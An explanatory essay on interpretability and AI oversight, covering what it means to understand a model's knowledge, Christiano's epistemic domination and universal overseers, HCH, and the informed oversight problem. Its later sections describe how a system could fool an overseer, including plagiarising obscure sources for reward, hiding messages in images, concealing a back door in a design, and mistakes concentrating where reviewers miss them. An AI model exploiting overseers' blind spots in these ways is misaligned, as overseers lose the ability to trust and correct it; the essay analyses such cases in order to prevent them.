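# Can Humans Understand What an Advanced AI System Knows, and Should They Try?

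## What does it mean to understand what an AI system knows?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains AI systems by studying what goes on inside them. Most modern systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the material the network learns from, but not the weights, so they often cannot say what a finished network knows or how it arrives at its answers. Researchers disagree about how much of this people can come to understand, and about whether it is sensible to try to understand all of it.

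### How a network comes to hold knowledge nobody put there

A network starts out with random weights and produces nonsense. A training program feeds it an example, measures the error L in the output, and moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for millions or billions of examples, and no one ever writes down a method for telling a dog from a wolf.

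Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students follow this code without much trouble. Anyone can also inspect every number inside the trained network, and those numbers are in a sense a complete description of it, but nobody has a compact account of how it works.

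Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped found the safety team at the AI company OpenAI, treats training as a search. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he imagines a computation that takes a set of labelled images, looks through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. The program might respond to a particular curve that tends to appear in pictures labelled "dog", or a more sophisticated one might carry out long deductions about the scene. No engineer put the curve there. The search selected a program that uses it because such programs predicted the labels better, which is also a reason to think that the curve reflects something true about dogs.

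Networks now learn more in this way than most specialists know in several fields. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models also outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology. Two OpenAI models have since completed the institute's "hardest" cybersecurity test, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The lead is uneven, though. The best model met the required standard on only 41.25%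 of 240 real freelance projects, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

People who say that they understand a system may mean any of these:

1. They can predict its outputs.
2. They know the facts it relies on, including its latent knowledge, meaning facts that it uses in its predictions or choices but does not state.
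3. They know how it computes, that is, the steps that lead from input to output.
4. They could build it by hand, writing the working program themselves with no training involved.

A person can know exactly how a program computes without being able to predict what it will do. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an essay on an online forum, illustrates this with a tiny program that plays perfect chess. The program lists every possible continuation of the game as a branching tree, marks each final position as won, lost or drawn, and works backwards, giving every earlier position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. No real computer could finish the job, because there are 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three, and the number keeps growing rapidly. Still, a beginner could follow the description and a competent programmer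 could write the code. Both would know exactly how the program computes, but if a computer could run it to completion, neither could predict its move in a difficult position or hope for better than a draw against it.

The essay concludes that interpreting the program would mean fitting the whole tree into one's head. That follows only if interpreting means predicting. A person who wants to know how the program computes already has the full answer. The essay also discusses whether someone who memorised all the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could claim to have interpreted it, and its writer thinks most people would say no. Given enough time, the memoriser could calculate any of the model's outputs by hand, but would still have no idea what facts about the world the weights contain.

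People can also know that a result is true without understanding its proof. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. That is more than any human can digest, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but the checkers accepted it, so mathematicians now have strong grounds to believe that the hypothesis is true. To reuse the proof's ideas, other researchers need to follow the argument itself. By the end of November, El País reports, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a document setting out the central steps in ordinary mathematical language.

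Being able to build a system by hand is the most demanding standard of understanding in practice, at least for trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which people could write a strong image recogniser or Go player without any learning. Nobody has such a language, and they argue that, for now, people understand networks best through the rules for how networks develop and learn.

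Which of the four does someone need in order to judge whether a system is behaving well? In an online exchange, a questioner asked Christiano whether such a person must work out everything a model is doing, or only enough to be sure that it is doing nothing malign. Christiano answered that the person needs to understand what facts the model "knows". This requirement does not depend on how anyone defines "malign", and it is still narrower than fully understanding what the model does.

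His example is linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. To predict house prices, say, an analyst writes

price = b₀ + b₁·(floor area) + b₂·(age)

and lets the computer choose the three coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Christiano thinks that linear regression probably knows nothing that its user does not. Yet running it is far easier than designing a linear model by hand. So a person can know all the facts in a model that they would have struggled to write themselves. He does not spell out why the user already knows what the regression knows. Presumably it is because each coefficient states one simple relation, which the user can read off and compare with the same data. A network with billions of weights offers no such convenience, and the example leaves open how much harder the facts are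 to find when they are not sitting on the surface.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

A network contains no list of its beliefs, so claims about what a model "knows" need some justification. Christiano uses ascribed beliefs, which an observer attributes to a computation because they explain its outputs. *Towards formalizing universality* describes several ways to ascribe beliefs to an arbitrary computation.

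The simplest approach is to ask C questions and either treat its answers as its beliefs or infer which beliefs about unseen things would explain those answers. This works if C is honest and speaks the language of the questions, but not if it lies or speaks only Spanish and is questioned in English.

An observer can also suppose that C is trying to achieve something and ask what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. For example, if we assume that a chess program wants to win, its move in a given position may reveal a belief that Black wins a certain line of play. The move may instead reveal a rule of thumb such as "a pawn is worth 3 tempi" (a tempo is a turn gained or lost), even if the program doesn't contain that sentence anywhere.

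The observer can also look at how the output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, meaning divisible by something other than 1 and itself. Then C in some sense knows that 113327 is prime. If C would only probably have output 0, it knows that the number is probably prime. Christiano admits that this is awkward, because 113327 could not have been anything but prime, so "had the number been composite" describes an impossible situation. He is not sure that anyone can make the idea precise.

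These methods can give different results for the same program. An observer who assumes the chess program is playing to win will ascribe beliefs about chess to it, while one who assumes it is imitating human players will ascribe beliefs about what humans do. Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs and asks for a reasoner better informed than C under all of them, a relation he calls epistemic domination. Roughly, an ascription is reasonable if the process of ascribing beliefs does not do the difficult computation itself. For example, an observer who solves a chess problem and then credits the answer to a pocket calculator has learned nothing about the calculator.

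One commenter on the post was unconvinced by the approach, arguing that inferring beliefs from outputs runs into the same problem as inferring preferences from outputs. The commenter had earlier shown that inferring preferences this way is impossible in general, even with a bias towards simple explanations. A chess program that throws away its queen may want to win but have a false belief about the position. It may have accurate beliefs and want to lose. Or it may want to win and know the position, but choose moves by a faulty procedure. The outputs fit all three explanations, so the observer has to decide beforehand what sort of mistakes the program makes. On this view, the observer is "prescribing beliefs" to the system, because the interpretation settles what the system believes, and the Spanish speaker and the liar are two instances of a general problem.

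Another commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that he does not assume there is any fact of the matter about what a system believes. An observer may say that the adding program has views about addition, or about which operations please God. These arbitrary attributions cause no problem, because a reasoner has trouble knowing as much as C only where C's computation makes its beliefs accurate.

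That reply also partly answers the charge of prescribing beliefs. If a reasoner is better informed than the system on every reasonable reading, nobody has to find the one true reading. The reply is much less help to someone who wants to know what a single network believes, because that person needs a particular reading and a reason to choose it. It also depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which Christiano identifies as the largest source of informality in his definition.

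### Overseers, amplified overseers and interpretability

The person who needs to know what an AI system knows is usually its overseer, who judges the system's actions and decides whether to reward, allow or stop them. A single human has limited time and education, so several proposals give the overseer help. An amplified overseer is a human assisted by many helpers or AI copies that split a question into parts and work on them separately.

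*My understanding of how IDA works*, a wiki page on a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification, describes how a team of AI assistants rates a proposed action on behalf of a human named Hugh. The assistants come from the previous round of training, and one of them coordinates the rest. If all goes well, they arrive at the rating Hugh would have given with a huge amount of time, tools for catching his errors and a team of philosophical advisers. They may still ask him small things, such as whether he likes chocolate, but he is otherwise uninvolved and never needs to understand the overall strategy. Whatever understanding exists belongs to the team, so anyone who asks whether humans can understand an advanced system has to decide whether the team's understanding counts.

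HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version. The name refers to itself because the arrangement is recursive. A human who receives a question may consult a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same kind of machine to consult. If she is asked whether a bridge is safe, she might pass on separate questions about the steel, the traffic and the wind. A perfect imitation of her answers each one and can consult further imitations. Nobody can build HCH. Christiano uses it as a precise stand-in for what a human would conclude after ideal reflection, though he concedes that it is a problematic one.

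An overseer of either kind can still have only the system's outputs to work from, and interpretability is supposed to provide more. One family of methods reads facts out of a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it handles a particular input. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) proposes training a network on an ordinary task, then training a second network, called an observer model, to predict some other property from snapshots of the first network's activations alone. For example, a network that represents an agent's whole surroundings has enough information to determine which paths are open to the agent, even if no part of the network stands for paths. If the observer model can name the open paths, the information was there in the activations. But the observer may have inferred the paths itself from something like a map, in which case the first network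 may never have used the fact that they were open.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithms that a network's weights implement. If it fully succeeded, it would yield the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording find missing, and perhaps a way to build such networks by hand. Christiano lists HCH equipped with interpretability techniques among the practical candidates for an overseer that could keep up with a trained network, but he thinks no candidate on his list is plausibly good enough without some further mechanism.

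There are two positions on how far this work should go. The first is that complete understanding is the wrong goal. People build an advanced system because it knows things they do not. Anyone who understood everything it knows, and why it was right, would be the system's equal or superior. No human can do this with a system far beyond human ability, and if someone could, there would have been little reason to build it.

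The opposing position is that an overseer has to know what the system knows, at least where it bears on a proposed action. A system that knows more than its overseer can propose an action that looks good on every ground the overseer can check but is harmful for a reason only the system knows. The difficulty of finding out what the system knows does not reduce this danger.

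## Does understanding everything a system knows make the interpreter its superior?

The argument against aiming for complete understanding takes only a few sentences to state, but it has several steps, and some are much weaker than others. For a person P and an advanced system S, it goes like this:

1. S knows things that no human knows, which is why people built it.
2. To understand everything S knows, P would have to know all of these things and why they are true.
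3. Anyone who knew all this could do whatever S can do.
4. P also knows things that S does not, so P would be S's superior, or at the very least its equal.
5. No human can equal a system far beyond human ability, so complete understanding is impossible.
6. If someone could, nobody would need S, so complete understanding would defeat the purpose of building it.

Writers who defend versions of this argument mean different things when they call one reasoner superior to another. Some compare what the two believe, while others compare how well they play chess or how few resources they need to produce a working program.

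### Comparing what two reasoners believe

Christiano gives the most precise account of what it means to be better informed. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he first considers a simple test that nobody could pass, which requires the better-informed reasoner to be closer to the truth about everything. Suppose two detectives have the same evidence, and one then learns that the suspect was near the scene. If the suspect is innocent, the detective who knows more will probably be further from the truth about his guilt.

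Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, who might be us. Call the two sets E₁ and E₂, and think of each as an endless table that gives an expected value for every quantity anyone might ask about. Our own beliefs are E. Then E₁ epistemically dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

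- X is the quantity in question. It might be a number that equals 1 if a bridge will hold and 0 if it will collapse. "Bounded" means that X cannot be arbitrarily large.
- E₁[X] is the value that E₁ gives for X.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two tables, such as "E₁ gives about 0.8 for X". It is "nice", roughly, if it is simple to define and a finite number of entries, read to a finite number of decimal places, would be enough to confirm it.
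- E[… | Φ(E₁, E₂)] is what we expect after learning that piece of information.

The left-hand side is our estimate of X after learning Φ. The right-hand side is our estimate of E₁'s figure for X. If the two are always equal, we go by E₁ whatever anyone tells us about the two tables.

In the bridge example, let E₁ be an overseer's beliefs and E₂ the beliefs we ascribe to a neural network. The overseer puts the chance that the bridge will hold at 0.8, and the network puts it at 0.3. We learn both numbers and nothing else. The right-hand side is 0.8, because we already know the overseer's figure. If the overseer dominates the network, the left-hand side must also be 0.8, so learning the network's figure should not change our estimate.

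Suppose we settled on 0.5 instead. The two sides no longer match, so the overseer does not dominate the network. If we reached 0.5 by taking a weighted average, the overseer's weight w satisfies 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5, so w = 0.4 and the network's weight is 0.6. We presumably gave the network more weight because we think it picked up something about the bridge that the overseer missed.

We may also never have trusted the overseer. We can check by asking what we would have believed after hearing only the overseer's figure. If the answer is 0.8, the network's figure lowered our estimate, so we think the network knows something the overseer doesn't. If we would have said 0.5 anyway, we just think the overseer is overconfident. Christiano acknowledges that his condition includes trust in E₁, which makes it slightly stronger than requiring E₁ to be better informed than E₂.

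A reasoner that dominates another can still be wrong on a given occasion. If the bridge collapses, the network's figure was the better one, and Christiano accepts that a system will sometimes get lucky with an assumption that a better-informed reasoner considers silly. The result also depends on who is comparing. We might trust a figure that came out of a long calculation but distrust the same figure if a programmer had typed it in as a guess. E₁ also has to include everything the third party knows, so, as one commenter pointed out, nobody else's beliefs can satisfy the equation if X is a random number the third party has just thought of.

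An overseer is universal if it epistemically dominates every computation up to a given size. The size limit is necessary because, for any fixed overseer, some larger computation could know more. Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation, and hopes that an overseer with a budget of kn can dominate a computation with a budget of n, for some constant k > 1.

A universal overseer is therefore better informed than the system by definition. Christiano sees this as the goal. His overseer is HCH or some other large arrangement, never a single unaided person. But the definition compares only beliefs. An overseer could satisfy it while being slower than the system, more expensive to run and unable to make the system's discoveries on its own. In what Christiano calls the practical case, the overseer may use the system as a hint, for instance by inspecting its weights and activations during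 training.

### Is a fully informed overseer just programming by hand?

Wei Dai, who took part in the online discussion of Christiano's work, argued in a comment on Alex Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* that an overseer who understands everything the model is doing throughout training is essentially programming it by hand, nudging its weights a little at a time. This would be a strange way to write a program, because someone who understood the model that well could probably write it much more efficiently by ordinary programming methods.

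Dai later argued that this would hurt competitiveness, meaning how close a safer way of building AI comes to performing as well as the unrestricted way. Programming by nudges should perform worse than less restricted programming, such as AI systems designing and writing other AI systems. Those methods presumably perform worse than ordinary machine learning, since otherwise machine learning would not be the standard that everyone tries to match. A training method that needs an all-knowing overseer should therefore come a distant third.

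Christiano answered that a universal reasoner is allowed to use an intuition "because it works". The reasoner needs further justification only when the intuition also implies facts that nobody can confirm using the data that showed it works. For example, a bank can check a network's predictions about which borrowers will repay against thousands of past loans, and use them because they are accurate, without knowing why these particular weights do better than others. But suppose the network makes its predictions partly by inferring which applicants are seriously ill, which repayment records do not show. If those inferences are good, the network knows something about the applicants that the bank does not, and a universal overseer would have to find this out.

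The nudging analogy is flawed because writing a program is a different job from overseeing training. A programmer has to choose every instruction. During training, the computer calculates which way to adjust each weight, and the overseer needs to know only what facts the resulting network relies on, as in Christiano's linear regression example.

The reply does not establish how much computation the overseer would need. In an earlier comment on Zhu's post, Dai doubted that a constant k would be enough. Reverse engineering a system may mean untangling convoluted algorithms and developing new theory to explain why they work, so the number of steps needed could grow much faster than the system. If k is 2, understanding a computation of a million steps takes two million steps, but if the number needed grows with the square of the computation's size, it takes a trillion. Another commenter suggested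 a weaker rule, under which the overseer treats any computation it cannot understand within kn steps as problematic. That would limit the overseer's work, but only by rejecting good systems that are hard to understand, so Dai's worry about competitiveness would remain.

### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a version of the problem. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from the former online reference work Arbital, he recalls that he never wrote a planned sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

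Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea to chess in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). If he could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move on each turn, he could play at least as well as that opponent by making the moves he predicted the opponent would make in his place.

This argument is sound for predicting outputs. Anyone who can work out the stronger player's move in every position, within the time the game allows, can play just as well by making the same moves. But an overseer mainly needs to know facts. Yudkowsky himself notes that exact prediction would take superhuman ability, because the predictor would also have to foresee the opponent's mistakes, which is more a matter of psychology than chess. Someone who only wants to know what the opponent has noticed about the position doesn't need to predict those mistakes.

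Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader asked below the article whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle, a person could. If a program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a clerk who does one step per second without stopping will arrive at the same move in about 32 years. The clerk can predict the program perfectly, but few people would call the clerk a strong chess player.

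Deep Blue is also a counterexample to the claim that whoever understands a system can match it. Its programmers knew its goal and how it searched through possible moves, but it still played far better chess than they did.

A person who cannot predict a system's moves can still know something about it. Yudkowsky imagines a chess computer that picks its moves at random, with the same probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. On every turn, his forecast is the same for both opponents, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. An unlikely move by the computer is probably a blunder, while an unlikely move by Kasparov probably has a point that Yudkowsky missed. He knows that Kasparov is trying to win and will probably succeed, even though he cannot predict the moves. Arbital explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

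Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a general proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

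Yampolskiy's proof treats anyone who can make the same decisions as the system as equally intelligent, which would make the clerk with the pencil a superintelligence. The proof works better if intelligence includes speed, but then it shows only that no person can predict the system in time. Yampolskiy also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility, so he does not claim to have shown that people cannot learn what such a system knows. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

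*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), however, uses game theory to argue that an AI system cannot outperform a human in every game if the human has access to its strategy, is rational and has a mind that the system cannot predict or control. Without access, the human has to guess the strategy and may guess wrong. An irrational human may choose a bad reply even to a strategy they know. A system that could predict the human's choices could prepare the best reply to them.

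Most of the difficulty lies in the rationality condition. A person who had Deep Blue's complete strategy would still have to find good replies to it, and that could take an enormous calculation. Aaronson (2013) notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that even predicting an agent's choices might take as much computing power as the agent uses to make them. He bases this on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

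### Cheng's proof from expert systems

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) gives a different argument that complete understanding is impossible. Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University starts by assuming that someone could fully explain a large language model, meaning that a set of human-readable rules describes what it does on every input. He argues that such rules are equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies explicit if-then rules. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are precisely the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

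Cheng points to the expert systems of the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. These programs succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. He thinks they failed because real expertise involves too many variables that depend on each other. He gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness of the blade, the gap between the bones and much else. The right value for each depends on all the others, so nobody could list the rules for every combination.

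The proof is flawed because it uses "expert system" in two senses. Cheng's claim that any readable set of rules is equivalent to an expert system holds only if the term covers every readable set of rules that could exist, but his claim that history has shown expert systems to be weak covers only the rules that people managed to write. The historical record shows that interviewing experts was a poor way to get enough rules, but not that better rules don't exist or that people couldn't read them if a training process found them first.

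*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) explains differently why expert systems fell short. They depended on human designers for both their data and their rules, and they could not learn new patterns from data. Making the rules harder to read would not have fixed either problem.

"Readable" is also ambiguous. Every language model's arithmetic is already a complete set of rules, and a patient person could read any one rule. If that counts as readable, Cheng's conclusion is false. If a person has to be able to grasp the whole set at once, he is probably right that nobody will manage this for a model with billions of weights, but the reason is the model's size, not the history of expert systems.

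Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. He considers his own conclusion stronger, because the theorem only establishes a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. But the trade-off is easier to defend, and it leaves open how many inputs a simpler explanation gets wrong and whether they matter.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting simple programs from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained each network on a single artificial task and recovered the programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Networks that could handle longer inputs than those used in training often implemented programs that people can read. People can therefore sometimes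 understand the rules a network learns, even though no programmer wrote them. It is an open question whether this also holds for language models, which learn a huge variety of tasks at once.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) comes closer to Cheng's target. It concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on as it processes each word. The researchers summarised how heads behaved on sample text, had another language model write Python programs to reproduce their attention patterns, and kept the programs that did best on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs could imitate the heads of three language models. At best, the median overlap between the real and imitated patterns was 70%, measured as the area they share divided by the area covered by either.

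The researchers then replaced a quarter of the heads with programs. In the best case, perplexity rose by an average of 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so this rise is like going from choosing among 10 equally likely words to choosing among 11.6. The models still performed well on several question-answering tests.

This is only partial evidence against Cheng. Three-quarters of the heads and the other parts of the networks stayed the same, and the heads that are easiest to imitate may also be the least important. A thousand programs is also a lot for one person to keep in mind. Still, these rules cover behaviour that no engineer in the 1980s could have written down, and replacing heads with them did not make the models useless. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that everything valuable lies in the unexplainable part.

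Cheng thinks researchers should keep using interpretability to narrow the most dangerous blind spots and to understand particular causes and effects inside a model. But he argues that a complete explanation is impossible, even with help from AI systems.

### Knowing an answer and being able to find it

Someone who is told that 8051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication. To find the factors without help, they might have tried dividing by each prime in turn, and would have succeeded only at the 23rd, 83. They now know as much about the factors of 8051 as whoever found them, but are no better at factoring a different number.

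A defender of the superiority argument could object that this person has only been told a result, while full understanding includes knowing how the system found it. But knowing how the system reached one answer does not give the person its skill in choosing a method for the next problem. The person can learn that 8051 is 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), which here gives 83 × 97. The same method will help with some other numbers, but anyone who tries it on 8057, starting again at 90², has to go through 490 squares before it works, even though 8057 is divisible by 7.

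Christiano describes a similar gap between finding and checking in machine learning. He imagines that training finds a program which makes deductions from a few assumptions, including that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The search may have gone through a vast number of other assumptions first. An overseer who can see this one, together with the training data, has much less to do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an assumption is true, given the data, are

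(odds before seeing the data) × P(data | true) / P(data | false).

If the overseer initially gives the program's claim about Bob a 1% chance of being true, and the data are 1,000 times more likely if it is true than if it is false, the probability rises to about 91%. The overseer now has good reason to believe the claim and can follow the program's deductions from it, without having had to come up with the idea.

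Zhu makes the same distinction in mathematics, where others have verified most of Srinivasa Ramanujan's results without acquiring his intuitions. But he suspects that HCH would need to reproduce such intuitions to be universal. Christiano's reply to Dai suggests that it would not, as long as it can learn every fact they reveal.

If P understood everything that S knows, P would know at least as much as S. Knowing one more fact that S doesn't, such as what P had for breakfast, would make P superior in knowledge. This is no more paradoxical than a student knowing everything in a textbook and also their own address.

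Understanding everything S knows implies equal skill only if it includes being able to carry out S's procedure on new problems or predict S's answers to them. Yudkowsky's chess argument depends on this more demanding reading. Even then, P may be skilled only in the sense that the clerk is, and would lose any game with a time limit.

Understanding everything S knows does not make P faster or more efficient than S. Deep Blue's programmers understood their program but could not match its speed, and P might use a thousand times more computing power to understand S than S uses to do its work. Dai's and Aaronson's points about the resources required suggest that the interpreter will usually be at a disadvantage here.

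This weakens both conclusions of the original argument. People may be able to learn something from S even if no human knew it before S was built. Humans have limited memory, speed and attention, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) considers the possibility that enough time, good explanations and suitable tools could make up for these limits. And people would still have reasons to build S even if they could understand everything it knew. S could find answers for them to check, such as the factors of 8051, and save them work, as calculators do for people who understand long division.

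## Why would an overseer need to know what the system knows?

The case for finding out what a system knows starts with how the system is trained. In reinforcement learning, a training program makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. A game has a built-in reward, such as one point for a win, but writing a good story or defending a computer network does not, so an overseer has to score each attempt. Training then favours whatever the overseer scores highly, which may include attempts with faults the overseer didn't notice.

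Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016. An overseer is informed if it can work out everything the system knows about how good a proposed action is. He thinks the rewards in reinforcement learning will encourage the right behaviour only if the overseer is informed.

### How a system can fool a smarter overseer

In one version of Christiano's main example, an overseer trains a system to write original fiction. Suppose the overseer reasons and writes better than the system and has read more than any critic, but the system copies a story from an obscure book in its training data. The overseer might have to search every book in existence to detect the copying, while the system only has to remember the one it used.

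Even a very good overseer can reward plagiarism. Suppose the system produces 1,000 stories during training and copies 100 of them from accomplished novelists. The overseer recognises 95 of the copies and gives them no reward, but misses the other five. It has misjudged only 0.5% of the stories, but those five receive higher rewards than any of the 900 original stories.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may also look unlike human ones, so reviewers' experience of checking colleagues' work may not help much.

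Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more exact condition. A system A chooses an action y with true value U(y), and an overseer B gives it the reward B(y). A maximises the true value by maximising its reward if B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means A can't predict which way B will be wrong. A system that writes stories can't exploit random scoring errors, but if the overseer reliably overrates copies of obscure books, it can earn more reward by copying them.

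Being smarter than the system may not help the overseer judge its output. One of Arbital's examples uses SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Anyone can calculate the string from the input, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string. Suppose the overseer wants strings made from inputs that begin with 111. The system knows which input it used, but even a much smarter overseer who sees only the string cannot tell whether that input began with 111.

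Being more capable than a system overall is therefore not enough to oversee it, and is different from knowing what the system knows. An accountant may know far more about accounting than a client, but the client knows where the money went. Someone who couldn't write a publishable page could still catch a plagiarist if they knew which book the plagiarist had used.

Watching the system closely may not be enough either. If the system looked up the book in an external memory, the overseer can check the record. But if the system has memorised the text in its weights, people would need new techniques to expose it. Christiano makes a similar point about network security. An overseer who sees every bit that crosses a connection may still not know that some of the bits are an attack. He is unsure whether any general solution exists, and says delegation may have inherent limits.

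### Why not reject whatever the overseer cannot understand?

A questioner in an online discussion suggested to Christiano that an overseer could give a low rating to any action whose rationale it couldn't follow, and that the system would then learn to propose only actions that made sense to the overseer.

Christiano objects that refusing proposals people can't understand would rule out many useful actions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". He doubts that waiting for a more capable overseer would solve this, because by the time the overseer understands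 the design, the system may be proposing more sophisticated ones.

The rule is also hard to apply. Every action has consequences that nobody has thought of, so the overseer can't neatly separate the actions it understands from those it doesn't. Even if the overseer could apply the rule, the plagiarised story would pass, because nothing about it is confusing.

The questioner also suggested that the system could explain its proposals. This works well when a good action comes with a short proof that it is good. Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, where the overseer wants a partly filled grid that can be completed. The overseer can find solutions itself, but most of them won't match the system's grid. A reader commented on the page that the system can show its grid can be completed by revealing the full solution.

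Suppose the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A system that has hidden a message could prove it by showing how to decode the picture, but it has no incentive to do so. If the system has hidden nothing, it has no short proof of that. The commenter expects most realistic cases to involve arguments on both sides, so the overseer would need a way to learn the arguments against an action.

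Rewarding a system for its explanations can create new problems. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, by William Saunders, examines Christiano's suggestion that the system should maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose a copied story scores 9 if the system doesn't disclose the source. Disclosing it lowers the score to 1 and adds a bonus of 3, for a total of 4, so the system does better by hiding the source. A bonus of 10 would raise the total for disclosure to 11. But an original story that scores 6, with a bonus of only 2 because there is little to reveal, would total 8, so the system would then do better by plagiarising and disclosing the source.

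Saunders' *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead proposes catching the system rarely but penalizing it heavily. It assumes that the overseer can describe a set of possible hints that always includes one that would expose the system. For the plagiarist, the hints might be the titles of a million books. If the overseer checks one title at random and copying gains the system 3 points, the penalty has to exceed 3 million points for copying to lose points on average.

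The system also has to understand how the scheme changes its rewards, and it may not learn this from a penalty it almost never receives. Saunders lists estimating the chance of detection among the problems a more general version would have to solve.

### What a universal overseer would guarantee

A universal overseer, one that epistemically dominates every computation up to a given size, would avoid these problems by knowing whatever the system knows. Suppose the system has a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, and write U(a) for the true value of an action. E₁ stands for the overseer's expectations and E for ours. The argument runs as follows:

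1. The overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be, so the reward is r(a) = E₁[U(a)].
2. The system chooses a₁. We assume that it always picks the action with the higher reward, so r(a₁) > r(a₂).
3. The overseer therefore expects a₁ to be better than a₂.
4. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the system's and our own, whatever we learn about them. Let X = U(a₁) − U(a₂), and let Φ be the information that the overseer rated a₁ higher, along with anything we have found out about the system's beliefs. Domination then gives E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ], which is greater than 0.
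5. So we should expect a₁ to be better too.

Step 4 is the crucial step. Suppose the overseer rates a₁, a design for a new computer, at 8 and another design, a₂, at 6. We then learn that the system itself rates a₁ at only 1, because the design contains a back door that would let an attacker take over the machine. With an ordinary overseer, we would now prefer a₂, because the system's rating evidently reflects something the overseer missed.

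A universal overseer would already have known about the back door if it was going to work. It would have rated a₁ much lower, and the system would have chosen a₂. The system could still disagree with the overseer, but we would have no reason to think it disagreed because the overseer had overlooked something.

The guarantee is only about what we should expect to happen. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano concedes that not expecting a trick to succeed is weaker than knowing that it will fail. He thinks the weaker guarantee is good enough. People worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, he argues, so a technique that removes the grounds for this expectation resolves the worry.

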